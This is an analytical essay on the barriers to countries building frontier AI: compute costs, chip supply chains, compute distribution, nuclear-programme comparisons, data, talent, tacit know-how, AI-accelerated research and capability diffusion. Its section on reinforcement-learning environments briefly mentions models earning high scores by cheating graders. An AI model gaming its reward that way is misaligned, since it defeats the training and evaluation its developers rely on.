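One training run uses up only part of the value of a $4.9 billion cluster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. The 100-day run in the example takes up 7 per cent of that period, or about $340 million of the cluster's value. A developer who rents the chips would pay closer to that amount, plus the owner's profit. Electricity adds less than $50 million, even at ten US cents per kilowatt-hour with every chip running at full power. That bill is small beside the price of the chips, so the hard part is getting a large enough electricity connection.

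The same arithmetic gives very different answers for smaller and larger models:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Example | Chips for 100 days | Power for the chips | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²⁴ | Apertus (Switzerland) | 700 | 1.5 MW | $60 million |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's threshold for systemic risk | 1,200 | 2.6 MW | $100 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 58,000 | 130 MW | $4.9 billion |
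| 10²⁸ | None known | 1.2 million | 2,600 MW | $97 billion |

The last row is not far off. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity is therefore growing about 3.3 times a year, the same rate that Stanford HAI gives for the computing power behind AI models since 2022. Better chips offset some of the cost, but computation per dollar doubles only about every two and a half years, so a developer who wants to keep pace has to spend about two and a half times as much each year as the year before.

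Forecasts for 2030 extend these trends a long way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) projected that the leading machine in 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thought a single training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, using tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts. His number of chips fits the formula, but his power figure looks too low. At the efficiency of today's best sites, 5 gigawatts would run only about a tenth of the chips needed to finish in 100 days, so his forecast depends on much better chips, a much longer run or both.

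### Which countries have such a cluster?

Epoch AI converts different chips into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The cluster in the example is equivalent to about 146,000 H100s. The measure does not account for differences in memory and networking, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips.

The United States has many clusters of this size. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate and could finish the run in about ten days. Four more American sites have over 750,000 each.

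China's known sites fall slightly short. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with 123,000 H100-equivalents, possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Training there would take about 120 days, assuming that Huawei's chips spend no more time idle than Nvidia's. The extra 20 days would hardly keep anyone out of the frontier group. Chinese companies may also have larger clusters that Epoch AI has not found, since its database covered only about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026.

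Malaysia probably has a large enough cluster too. Epoch AI puts the DayOne Nusajaya site in Johor at 473 megawatts, more than three times what the example needs. But Malaysia has no developer anywhere near the frontier. According to Globaïa's figures, Norway and Australia each have a site about a third as large as the one in the example. Either site would need nine or ten months for the run, and the model would be well behind the frontier when it came out.

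The site in Norway belongs to CoreWeave, an American cloud company, so the Norwegian government could not simply decide to train a model there. Such arrangements are common. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not guarantee control if a foreign company runs the site. A host government can tax or regulate a data centre. As a last resort it can seize the site, but it would then own ageing chips and might not get replacements.

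### Why one training run is not enough

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That would pay for almost thirty training runs like the one in the example, at $340 million each. Anthropic's newest models may well take several times more compute than Grok 4, but their final training runs would still be a small part of the spending.

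Developers spend some of the rest on experiments. Nobody can calculate in advance which network design or mixture of training text will work best, so they train many smaller models, change one thing at a time and extrapolate from the results. Some large runs also fail. A country that follows a published recipe can skip much of this, which is one reason following the frontier costs less than leading it.

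Reinforcement learning has become another large expense. The model attempts each task many times, often writing thousands of tokens per attempt. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, before any training on it, and the model learns little from a batch of attempts if all of them succeed or all of them fail. The chips also work less efficiently than in pre-training, when they process long stretches of text at once. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again for each step.

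Serving users also takes 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes. A service has therefore used as much compute as pre-training once it has processed three times as many tokens as the model trained on, or 126 trillion in the example. If 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day, the service reaches that total in about four months. An AI agent working on a long programming task can use far more than 10,000 tokens.

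An estimate for China shows the same pattern. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the country's uses of AI and estimates that serving users takes about 431,000 H100-equivalents and training takes about 128,000. The article acknowledges a lot of guesswork, but serving would still need more chips than training even if the ratio were off by a factor of two.

A government that wants a model for its own ministries can avoid most of the cost of serving it. To reach the frontier, it would still have to pay for experiments and reinforcement learning, which is hard without revenue from customers.

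### The supply chain

Nearly every country that trains a model buys its chips from abroad, and the chips come through a remarkably narrow series of companies.

The most complex equipment in the chain is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print patterns smaller than a virus on silicon wafers. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and it relies on mirrors from Germany and light sources from California.

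A fabrication plant then prints, etches and coats each wafer repeatedly over several months to build up the circuits. TSMC does this for nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, though it is also building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Samsung and Intel have EUV machines too but make few of the chips that AI developers want.

High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and consists of memory chips stacked so that the processor can read a model's weights quickly. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip. TSMC joins the memory and the processor into one package.

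Separate companies design the chips. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, in firms with tens of thousands of employees. Nvidia designed about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and its chips provided over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use.

Finally, the chips need a building with enough power and cooling. More countries can do this than any of the other steps, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

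| Step | Main companies | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | 1 (ASML) | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of leading AI chips | 1 dominant (TSMC) | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | 5 largest (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei) | United States, China |
| Data centres | 5 own about 71 per cent of AI compute (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle) | United States |

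The AI supply chain has fewer manufacturers at many steps than the one behind nuclear technology. Belfield notes that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three. No country, including the United States, has the whole AI chain at home.

China comes closest to having its own chip supply chain, because American export controls have pushed it to build one. But Huawei's chips come from processes several years behind TSMC's, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's main constraint for now is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese producers expand. Even then Huawei would not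 catch up, because Nvidia's chips will get about nine times as much computation out of each gigabyte. If one of the world's two largest economies struggles this much to reproduce the chain, a middle power could not realistically do so alone.

Most countries don't need to reproduce the chip supply chain to train a large model. A company in Poland or Brazil needs to buy or rent finished chips, but it doesn't need the lithography machines used to make them. The small number of suppliers becomes an obstacle if governments restrict sales or there are too few chips to go round.

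High-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. An executive at Micron, one of the three memory makers, called the shortage the worst mismatch between supply and demand in 25 years in the industry. The same companies make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and demand for AI chips pushed up prices in those industries too in 2025. A government that decides today to build a large cluster probably has to outbid the big AI companies or wait behind them, and most of those companies already want more chips than they can get.

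### Who has the world's compute?

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent. Epoch AI published these estimates in October 2026, using customs records and data on domestic production.

The distribution looks more lopsided by ownership. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70 per cent of total compute, and Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the largest American owners. That figure excludes smuggled chips and the capacity Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a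 range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China.

China's total is therefore uncertain, at perhaps 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk reached about 2.7 million by counting chips, including rented Western capacity, and 2.8 million by counting uses. The two figures are close, but the count by uses assumes that about 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any given moment. The author considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, and that range alone would put the estimate anywhere from about 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

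Even 2 million H100-equivalents would make almost fourteen clusters like the one in the example. China therefore has enough chips for a frontier-sized training run but too few for all the work around it, so its companies have to choose between experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers more often than their American rivals do. They also have less money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. They trail by only six or seven months, which suggests that a large disadvantage in compute causes a fairly small delay, at least for a country with as many engineers as China and several million chips.

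The position of the other countries is less clear. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, the total was about 20 million, and the other countries' 18 per cent share was about 3.6 million. That would be enough for about two dozen clusters like the one in the example, but the chips are spread across many countries and American cloud companies own a large share of them.

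Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found public cloud computing for AI in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only such country in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Deloitte, also citing the institute, gives a total of 34 countries but the same 24 with training chips.

These figures help identify countries with no suitable chips in public clouds, but they show little about how much compute the other countries have. The researchers counted a location if a cloud company offers the right type of chip there, however many it has. Of the 132 locations, 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. By that measure the EU is ahead of the United States, which has about 20 per cent of the locations but 72 per cent of the compute. The study also covers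 only public clouds, so it misses clusters that companies and governments keep for themselves.

### Horinger and the limits of electricity

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows that chips are the scarce input in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts and a cost of $6.4 billion. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site had only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. It has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 1.1 million H100-equivalents to almost 1.5 million, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5 per cent.

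Epoch AI's researchers estimated these numbers largely from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much power the chips could draw. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, they estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, and checked the power against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. This method can easily be wrong by a fifth or more, but not by enough to close a gap of this size.

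Horinger, in China, uses 14 per cent as much power as Colossus 2 but has 5.5 per cent as much compute, so it gets about 40 per cent as much compute from each megawatt. China can supply the electricity, but its chips are less efficient and it has too few of them. According to Xataka, the bottleneck in the West is electricity.

Horinger's first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 by early 2028, almost enough for the run in the example. But the largest American site will probably have doubled in capacity at least twice by then.

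How much electricity limits a smaller country depends on how large a computing site it wants to run. Switzerland uses about 6.5 gigawatts on average. The example cluster would add 2 or 3 per cent to that, about as much as a large factory or two, and the 700 chips for a model like Apertus would add a negligible amount. A site the size of Colossus 2 would add roughly a fifth, and few small countries could connect it to the grid within a couple of years.

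### How the cost compares with nuclear programmes

The Manhattan Project had cost the United States about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. More than four-fifths of this went on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the enriched uranium and plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, accounted for about 4 per cent. The leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has a breakdown also spend most of their money on physical inputs, but the share is smaller, with chips and computing time making up 54 to 62 per cent of their total spending.

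The AI industry as a whole passed the Manhattan Project in scale long ago. Its capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, or about one Manhattan Project every two weeks. Colossus 2 alone comes to about $47 billion at Epoch AI's usual cost per megawatt. Epoch AI also reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, while the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent in its peak year.

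The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to what a bomb costs, however. Its leaders were in a great hurry and did not know which method of making fissile material would work, so they paid for several at once. South Africa is a better comparison for a middle-sized economy. It built six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, then dismantled them. F. W. de Klerk, the president who disclosed the programme in 1993, put its cost at roughly 700 to 800 million rand. Because the rand lost so much value in those years, that could be anything from about $500 million to $1.5 billion in today's money, and the figure may leave out some of the enrichment work. Still, South Africa probably spent less than a tenth of what the Manhattan Project cost.

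For a country with a GDP of $1 trillion, about the size of Switzerland's, a nuclear weapons programme like South Africa's would cost around 0.1 per cent of one year's GDP, spread over a decade or more. Buying the chips to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $100 million, a tenth as much, and renting them would cost far less. If the aim is to have trained a large model, the financial barrier is lower than for a bomb.

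The cost is much higher at the frontier. The cluster in the example would cost 0.5 per cent of a year's GDP, but it would cover only the final training run. If experiments and reinforcement learning raise the number of chips needed fourfold, which may be an underestimate, the hardware would cost about $20 billion. Spread over its four-year life, that is 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. To keep up with the leaders, the country would have to multiply this spending by two and a half each year. It would pass 3 per cent of GDP in the third year, more than many such countries spend on their armed forces. Anthropic's current spending on compute, close to $40 billion a year, would be 4 per cent of the country's GDP.

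South Africa never faced rising costs of this kind, because its bombs did not become useless when the Americans built better ones. However, a government whose national model disappoints can recover some of the cost of its cluster by renting out the chips, whereas an enrichment plant for weapons has no customers. Money also matters more as a barrier in AI, because a country that has enough of it can currently buy or rent most of what it needs for training, unless it is under export controls. Money was seldom the main obstacle to building a bomb, because no one sells weapons-grade uranium at any price, and a country that tries to make its own faces inspectors, sanctions and possibly air strikes.

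## How far do data, skilled people and know-how limit entry?

A country with enough chips also needs training data and people who know how to train a model. It can buy most of the data. Good researchers are harder to get, and for a country that wants to reach the frontier, the experience those researchers gain from earlier training runs is hardest to acquire.

### Data

Most pre-training text comes from the public web, where anyone can copy it. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has given away snapshots of the web since 2008. In 2024 the AI company Hugging Face removed duplicates, spam and other junk from these snapshots and published FineWeb, a free collection of 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as the Swiss universities used to train Apertus. Large companies filter their text more carefully and add their own sources, but this seems to give them only a small advantage. On Sber's own tests,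 its base model performed about as well as DeepSeek's, which would be surprising if Chinese developers had far better text.

Some useful text isn't free. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. A university project couldn't afford such sums, but Anthropic now spends $1.5 billion on compute in about two weeks.

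Leading developers gain more of an edge from data that people write specifically for the later stages of training. Much of it consists of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks and a grader. The model attempts a task, such as making a table of revenue by region, and the grader (usually software or another model) scores the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for Epoch AI's newsletter, and the interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is that a model can't earn a high score by cheating.

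A task also has to be the right difficulty for the model that trains on it. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 64 attempts, a model with a 2 per cent success rate has a 73 per cent chance. For a weaker model with a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is only 6 per cent, so it would usually learn nothing. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70 per cent. A follower can therefore learn little from the leaders' newest tasks but a lot from older ones that have become too easy for the leaders' models.

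Most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Ten thousand of them at $1,000 each would cost $10 million. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that the compute to train on each task costs $2,400, which would add about $24 million. A middle power could afford that. Staying at the frontier costs far more, and Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

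The companies that sell this data have grown quickly. Mercor hires lawyers, doctors, writers and people with doctorates to evaluate models' answers. It earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from model developers (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*). Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese customers (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

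Chinese developers already buy a lot from such companies. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), though that covers more than environments. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* says Chinese laboratories have reportedly bought the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. An American developer can pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights, but the vendor's staff will still know which mistakes to avoid when they build something similar for the next customer.

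Users' conversations are harder to buy. A company with hundreds of millions of users can see where its model fails and turn those failures into new training tasks, while a new national model starts with hardly any users. Synthetic data, or training material written by a model, fills part of the gap. A developer can train a model on its own successful attempts at a task or on a stronger model's answers.

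Language is a problem for most countries outside China and the English-speaking world. Bulgarian, for example, has around seven million speakers and makes up well under 1 per cent of the web. The Bulgarian institute INSAIT worked around this by building its model, BgGPT, on Google's Gemma 2, which had already learned arithmetic, programming and other skills, mostly from English text. INSAIT trained it further on about 100 billion tokens, 85 billion of them Bulgarian. The total was less than 1 per cent of the 13 trillion tokens Google used for the largest Gemma 2. Training on new text tends to make models lose old skills, so INSAIT trained several copies on different portions of the data and merged their weights, which limits the loss.

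*Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei et al., 2025) reports that in December 2024 BgGPT achieved some of the best results on Bulgarian school exams and in some cases beat ChatGPT. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since, so BgGPT may well have lost its lead. But the method still works, and a developer that trains from scratch can also have its model learn general skills from English and then add its own language. A country with a small language can still train a large model, though it is harder to make one that speaks the language well.

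### People

The leading companies do not publish how many researchers they employ. Anthropic had about 940 staff at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, but these figures include salespeople, lawyers and other staff. Author lists are another rough guide. DeepSeek named about 200 people on its 2025 paper about the R1 model, while Google's report on Gemini 2.5 named more than 3,000. Such lists tend to overstate the number of researchers, because they often include people who labelled data or helped only briefly. A few hundred able people therefore seem to be enough to follow the leaders closely. Most rich countries have that many, but the difficulty is getting them to work on a national model.

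Many researchers leave the country where they studied. The think tank MacroPolo traced researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China but only 28 per cent worked there, while 18 per cent had taken theirs in the United States and 42 per cent worked there.

The United States seems to have become less attractive to newcomers since then. Stanford HAI's 2026 index reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. But most people who were already there have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found in 2025 that 87 of them still did. At that rate, the American lead would shrink slowly, mainly because fewer young people are arriving.

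*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, is more optimistic about the middle powers and proposes that they build frontier models together. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggests that the project could "call home" many of them.

The figure is so high because it includes anyone who either comes from a middle power or works in one. A French professor who has spent thirty years in California counts, and so does an American who works in London. The figure excludes only the 13 people who both come from the United States or China and work in one of the two. The memo doesn't give the number of the 87 who now work outside those two countries. If 30 did and the other 57 had emigrated to the United States or China, the total would still be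 87, but the middle powers would employ fewer than a third of the list. Under an equally generous rule, the United States could probably claim most of these people too.

MacroPolo's figures allow a rough check. In its sample, 30 per cent worked outside the United States and China, and 35 per cent had earned their first degree outside those two countries. Being in either group passes the memo's test, so at most 65 per cent would pass, and the real share must be lower because many people work where they studied.

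The two samples are quite different, which probably explains part of the gap. Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 most-cited people who labelled themselves "machine learning" on Google Scholar. Citations build up over decades, so the list skews towards older researchers and is a poor guide to who could manage a large training run today. The 87 are best seen as people the middle powers could try to recruit.

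Recruiting experienced researchers would be expensive. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which few ministries could match. Some researchers go home for other reasons. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent in 2025, and the French computer scientist Yann LeCun left Meta to start a company in Paris. LeCun has long argued that large language models are a dead end, and his company is pursuing a different approach, so his move has not brought France much closer to building a rival to GPT.

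### Know-how

Experienced researchers also know things they cannot easily write down. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, and the usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing a nuclear weapon also depends on tacit knowledge, so a country could have all the documents and still struggle.

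They drew on interviews with American weapon designers and on the history of early programmes. At the start of the Manhattan Project, some physicists expected the design to be a small job once they had the fissile material. Los Alamos ended up with thousands of staff, many of whom worked out by trial and error how to cast explosives and machine metal precisely enough. Later designers could simulate explosions on computers, but the simulations were approximate, and designers needed years of comparing them with real tests to learn when to trust them. Even countries with inside information needed time. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American design from its spies and still took until 1949.

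MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could lose the ability to design nuclear weapons. If designers retired without testing weapons or training successors, later generations would have to reinvent much of the work, although they would have better computers and would know that a bomb was possible. The United States has since had a similar problem on a small scale, when it tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material in one of its warheads. It had kept few records and almost all the experts had left, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2009. Los Alamos eventually discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised.

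The argument about tacit knowledge is weaker for a country's first bomb. Britain and the Soviet Union also had to build reactors and make plutonium, which accounts for much of their delay. South Africa used the simplest design for its bombs and never tested one. Tacit knowledge probably matters most for compact, reliable warheads and much less for a crude device.

A developer can afford only a few large training runs, and extrapolating to them from smaller experiments takes judgement. Its engineers also have to keep thousands of chips working together. While Meta was training the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Engineers training Meta's earlier OPT-175B model restarted the run at least 35 times because of hardware failures, according to the logbook Meta published in 2022. When the model's error suddenly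 jumped, they went back to an earlier saved version and made smaller adjustments to the weights.

DeepSeek's papers are the best evidence that people can write much of this knowledge down. Its December 2024 report on V3 describes the network's design, a way to save memory by training with 8-bit numbers, and a schedule that keeps chips calculating while they exchange data. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier version. The R1 paper, published a month later, explains how to teach a model to reason by rewarding correct answers and describes two methods that failed. Other developers, including Sber, soon built on these papers.

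But DeepSeek did not publish its training data, and its own researchers had learned through experience rather than from a paper. The hedge fund behind the company had run large computing clusters for years, and the team had already trained two generations of language models. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had studied and worked only in China. So a country can build this experience at home, at least if it has China's supply of engineers and a company willing to pay for several attempts.

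Money has not been enough to get some very rich companies past this stage. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta had plenty of compute and data but struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its next models on Google's Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI had a model at or near the frontier about two years after its launch in 2023, but its founding team brought experience largely from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. None of these cases is clean evidence. Apple, for example, spent far less on chips than its rivals.

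Reinforcement learning seems especially hard to pick up from papers. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier often prefer to train on examples of good answers, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to get working. That may be why Sber does better at pre-training.

The world is unlikely to lose the ability to train large models in the way MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. AI developers run experiments every day, whereas the United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Even if every experienced engineer retired tomorrow, the published models would still work, and new engineers could study them.

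### AI that does AI research

AI now does some of the work that used to require experienced people. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. This could help followers by making expertise cheaper, or it could help the leaders most because they have the best models.

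The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

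Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other laboratories' models. It seems clear that AI assistance speeds up AI development, but how much is far less clear, especially for work that is harder to score than a benchmark.

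OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete single research tasks. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not account for the whole increase.

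The agents do best at watching a long training run for signs of trouble, which is the kind of work that fills Meta's logbook. They are much weaker at deciding what to try, and some of OpenAI's researchers complained that they lack "research taste". The researchers responsible for the later stages of training OpenAI's two newest models credited people with every important idea they named. Pre-training researchers said the same of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, so this human advantage may not last.

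How much followers gain depends on how good their own agents are. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and both have so far progressed at the same pace. If only the leader's pace doubles, the follower will be nine months behind after a year, and the gap in ability will have tripled. If both double their pace, the gap in ability stays the same, but the follower covers it in half the time and so is only three months behind.

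A follower can rent agents from the leading companies, unless those companies refuse to serve its country. It can also run open-weight models that are a few months older. Either would greatly help a small team. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount.

The leaders still have better agents, because they use their new models before releasing them, and they run those agents with a great deal of compute. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. A follower with 200 researchers would pay about $120 million a year for the same usage, assuming 250 working days, and would also need chips to test what the agents produce. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit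 a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). That would put developers with little compute at a greater disadvantage.

Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals could learn a lot from its methods. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, a good part of the leaders' know-how is secret rather than tacit, so a departing employee could take it elsewhere or a rival could publish it.

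The leaders' advantage would grow much faster if each improvement in AI sped up the next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Even without that acceleration, AI research agents probably widen the gap at the frontier for now, though they also make it easier for a country that only wants a decent model of its own to build one.

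### Which is the highest barrier?

At the frontier, know-how is the biggest of these barriers. No vendor sells all of it, the leaders keep the most valuable parts secret, and a team usually has to build several generations of models to develop its own. Skilled people are the second-biggest barrier. A few hundred are enough, and many countries have trained that many, but a government has to compete for them with companies that can offer very high pay. Data is the smallest barrier, because the web is free and vendors sell most of the rest to anyone who can pay, including Chinese developers.

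The order changes for a country that is content to stay behind the frontier. Published methods supply most of the know-how, and the main difficulty is assembling a capable team, which Switzerland managed to do. Keeping such a team is harder, because ambitious researchers want to run large experiments and tend to move to where the chips are.

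## How does an AI capability spread after the first developer has it?

A country that can't train a frontier model can still get much of what the leading developers have made. Its developers can copy published methods, download a model, train on another model's answers, steal a model's weights, pay for access, or wait until building an equivalent becomes cheap. Other developers have usually matched a new AI capability through these routes within about half a year, far faster than nuclear weapons spread.

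As the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls, more countries can afford it, but matching the frontier gets more expensive. Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train, that the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, and that the leaders' spending on their newest model grows two and a half times a year, as it has recently. After three years, a follower could match the original model for about $37 million, but the leaders would be spending almost $16 billion on their newest one.

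### Published methods

A good paper lets other developers use a method without repeating the experiments that led to it. In late 2025, DeepSeek published a method called sparse attention. A language model normally compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. DeepSeek's version uses a small component that needs little computation to score the earlier tokens, then makes the full comparison only with the highest-scoring ones. The Chinese developer Z.ai adopted the method, according to Kyle Chan's written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Z.ai still needed chips, data and a training run of its own.

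Knowing that something is possible also helps other developers. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and explained little about how it was trained. Several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training compute of one of them, DeepSeek-R1, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1.

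The same article argues that copied methods are unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The leaders read the followers' papers too, so both sides benefit. A follower that understood a new method on the day it came out might still need three months to train a model with it.

### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can use the model without training it. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the time. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model has about 3 trillion weights and is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 from July. Those who downloaded the weights can keep them, whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government later decides.

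The download does not include everything needed to build a successor. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full recipe for the training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Moonshot shared more than most developers do. With Kimi K3, it published a technical report and some of its software for running models across many chips, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes.

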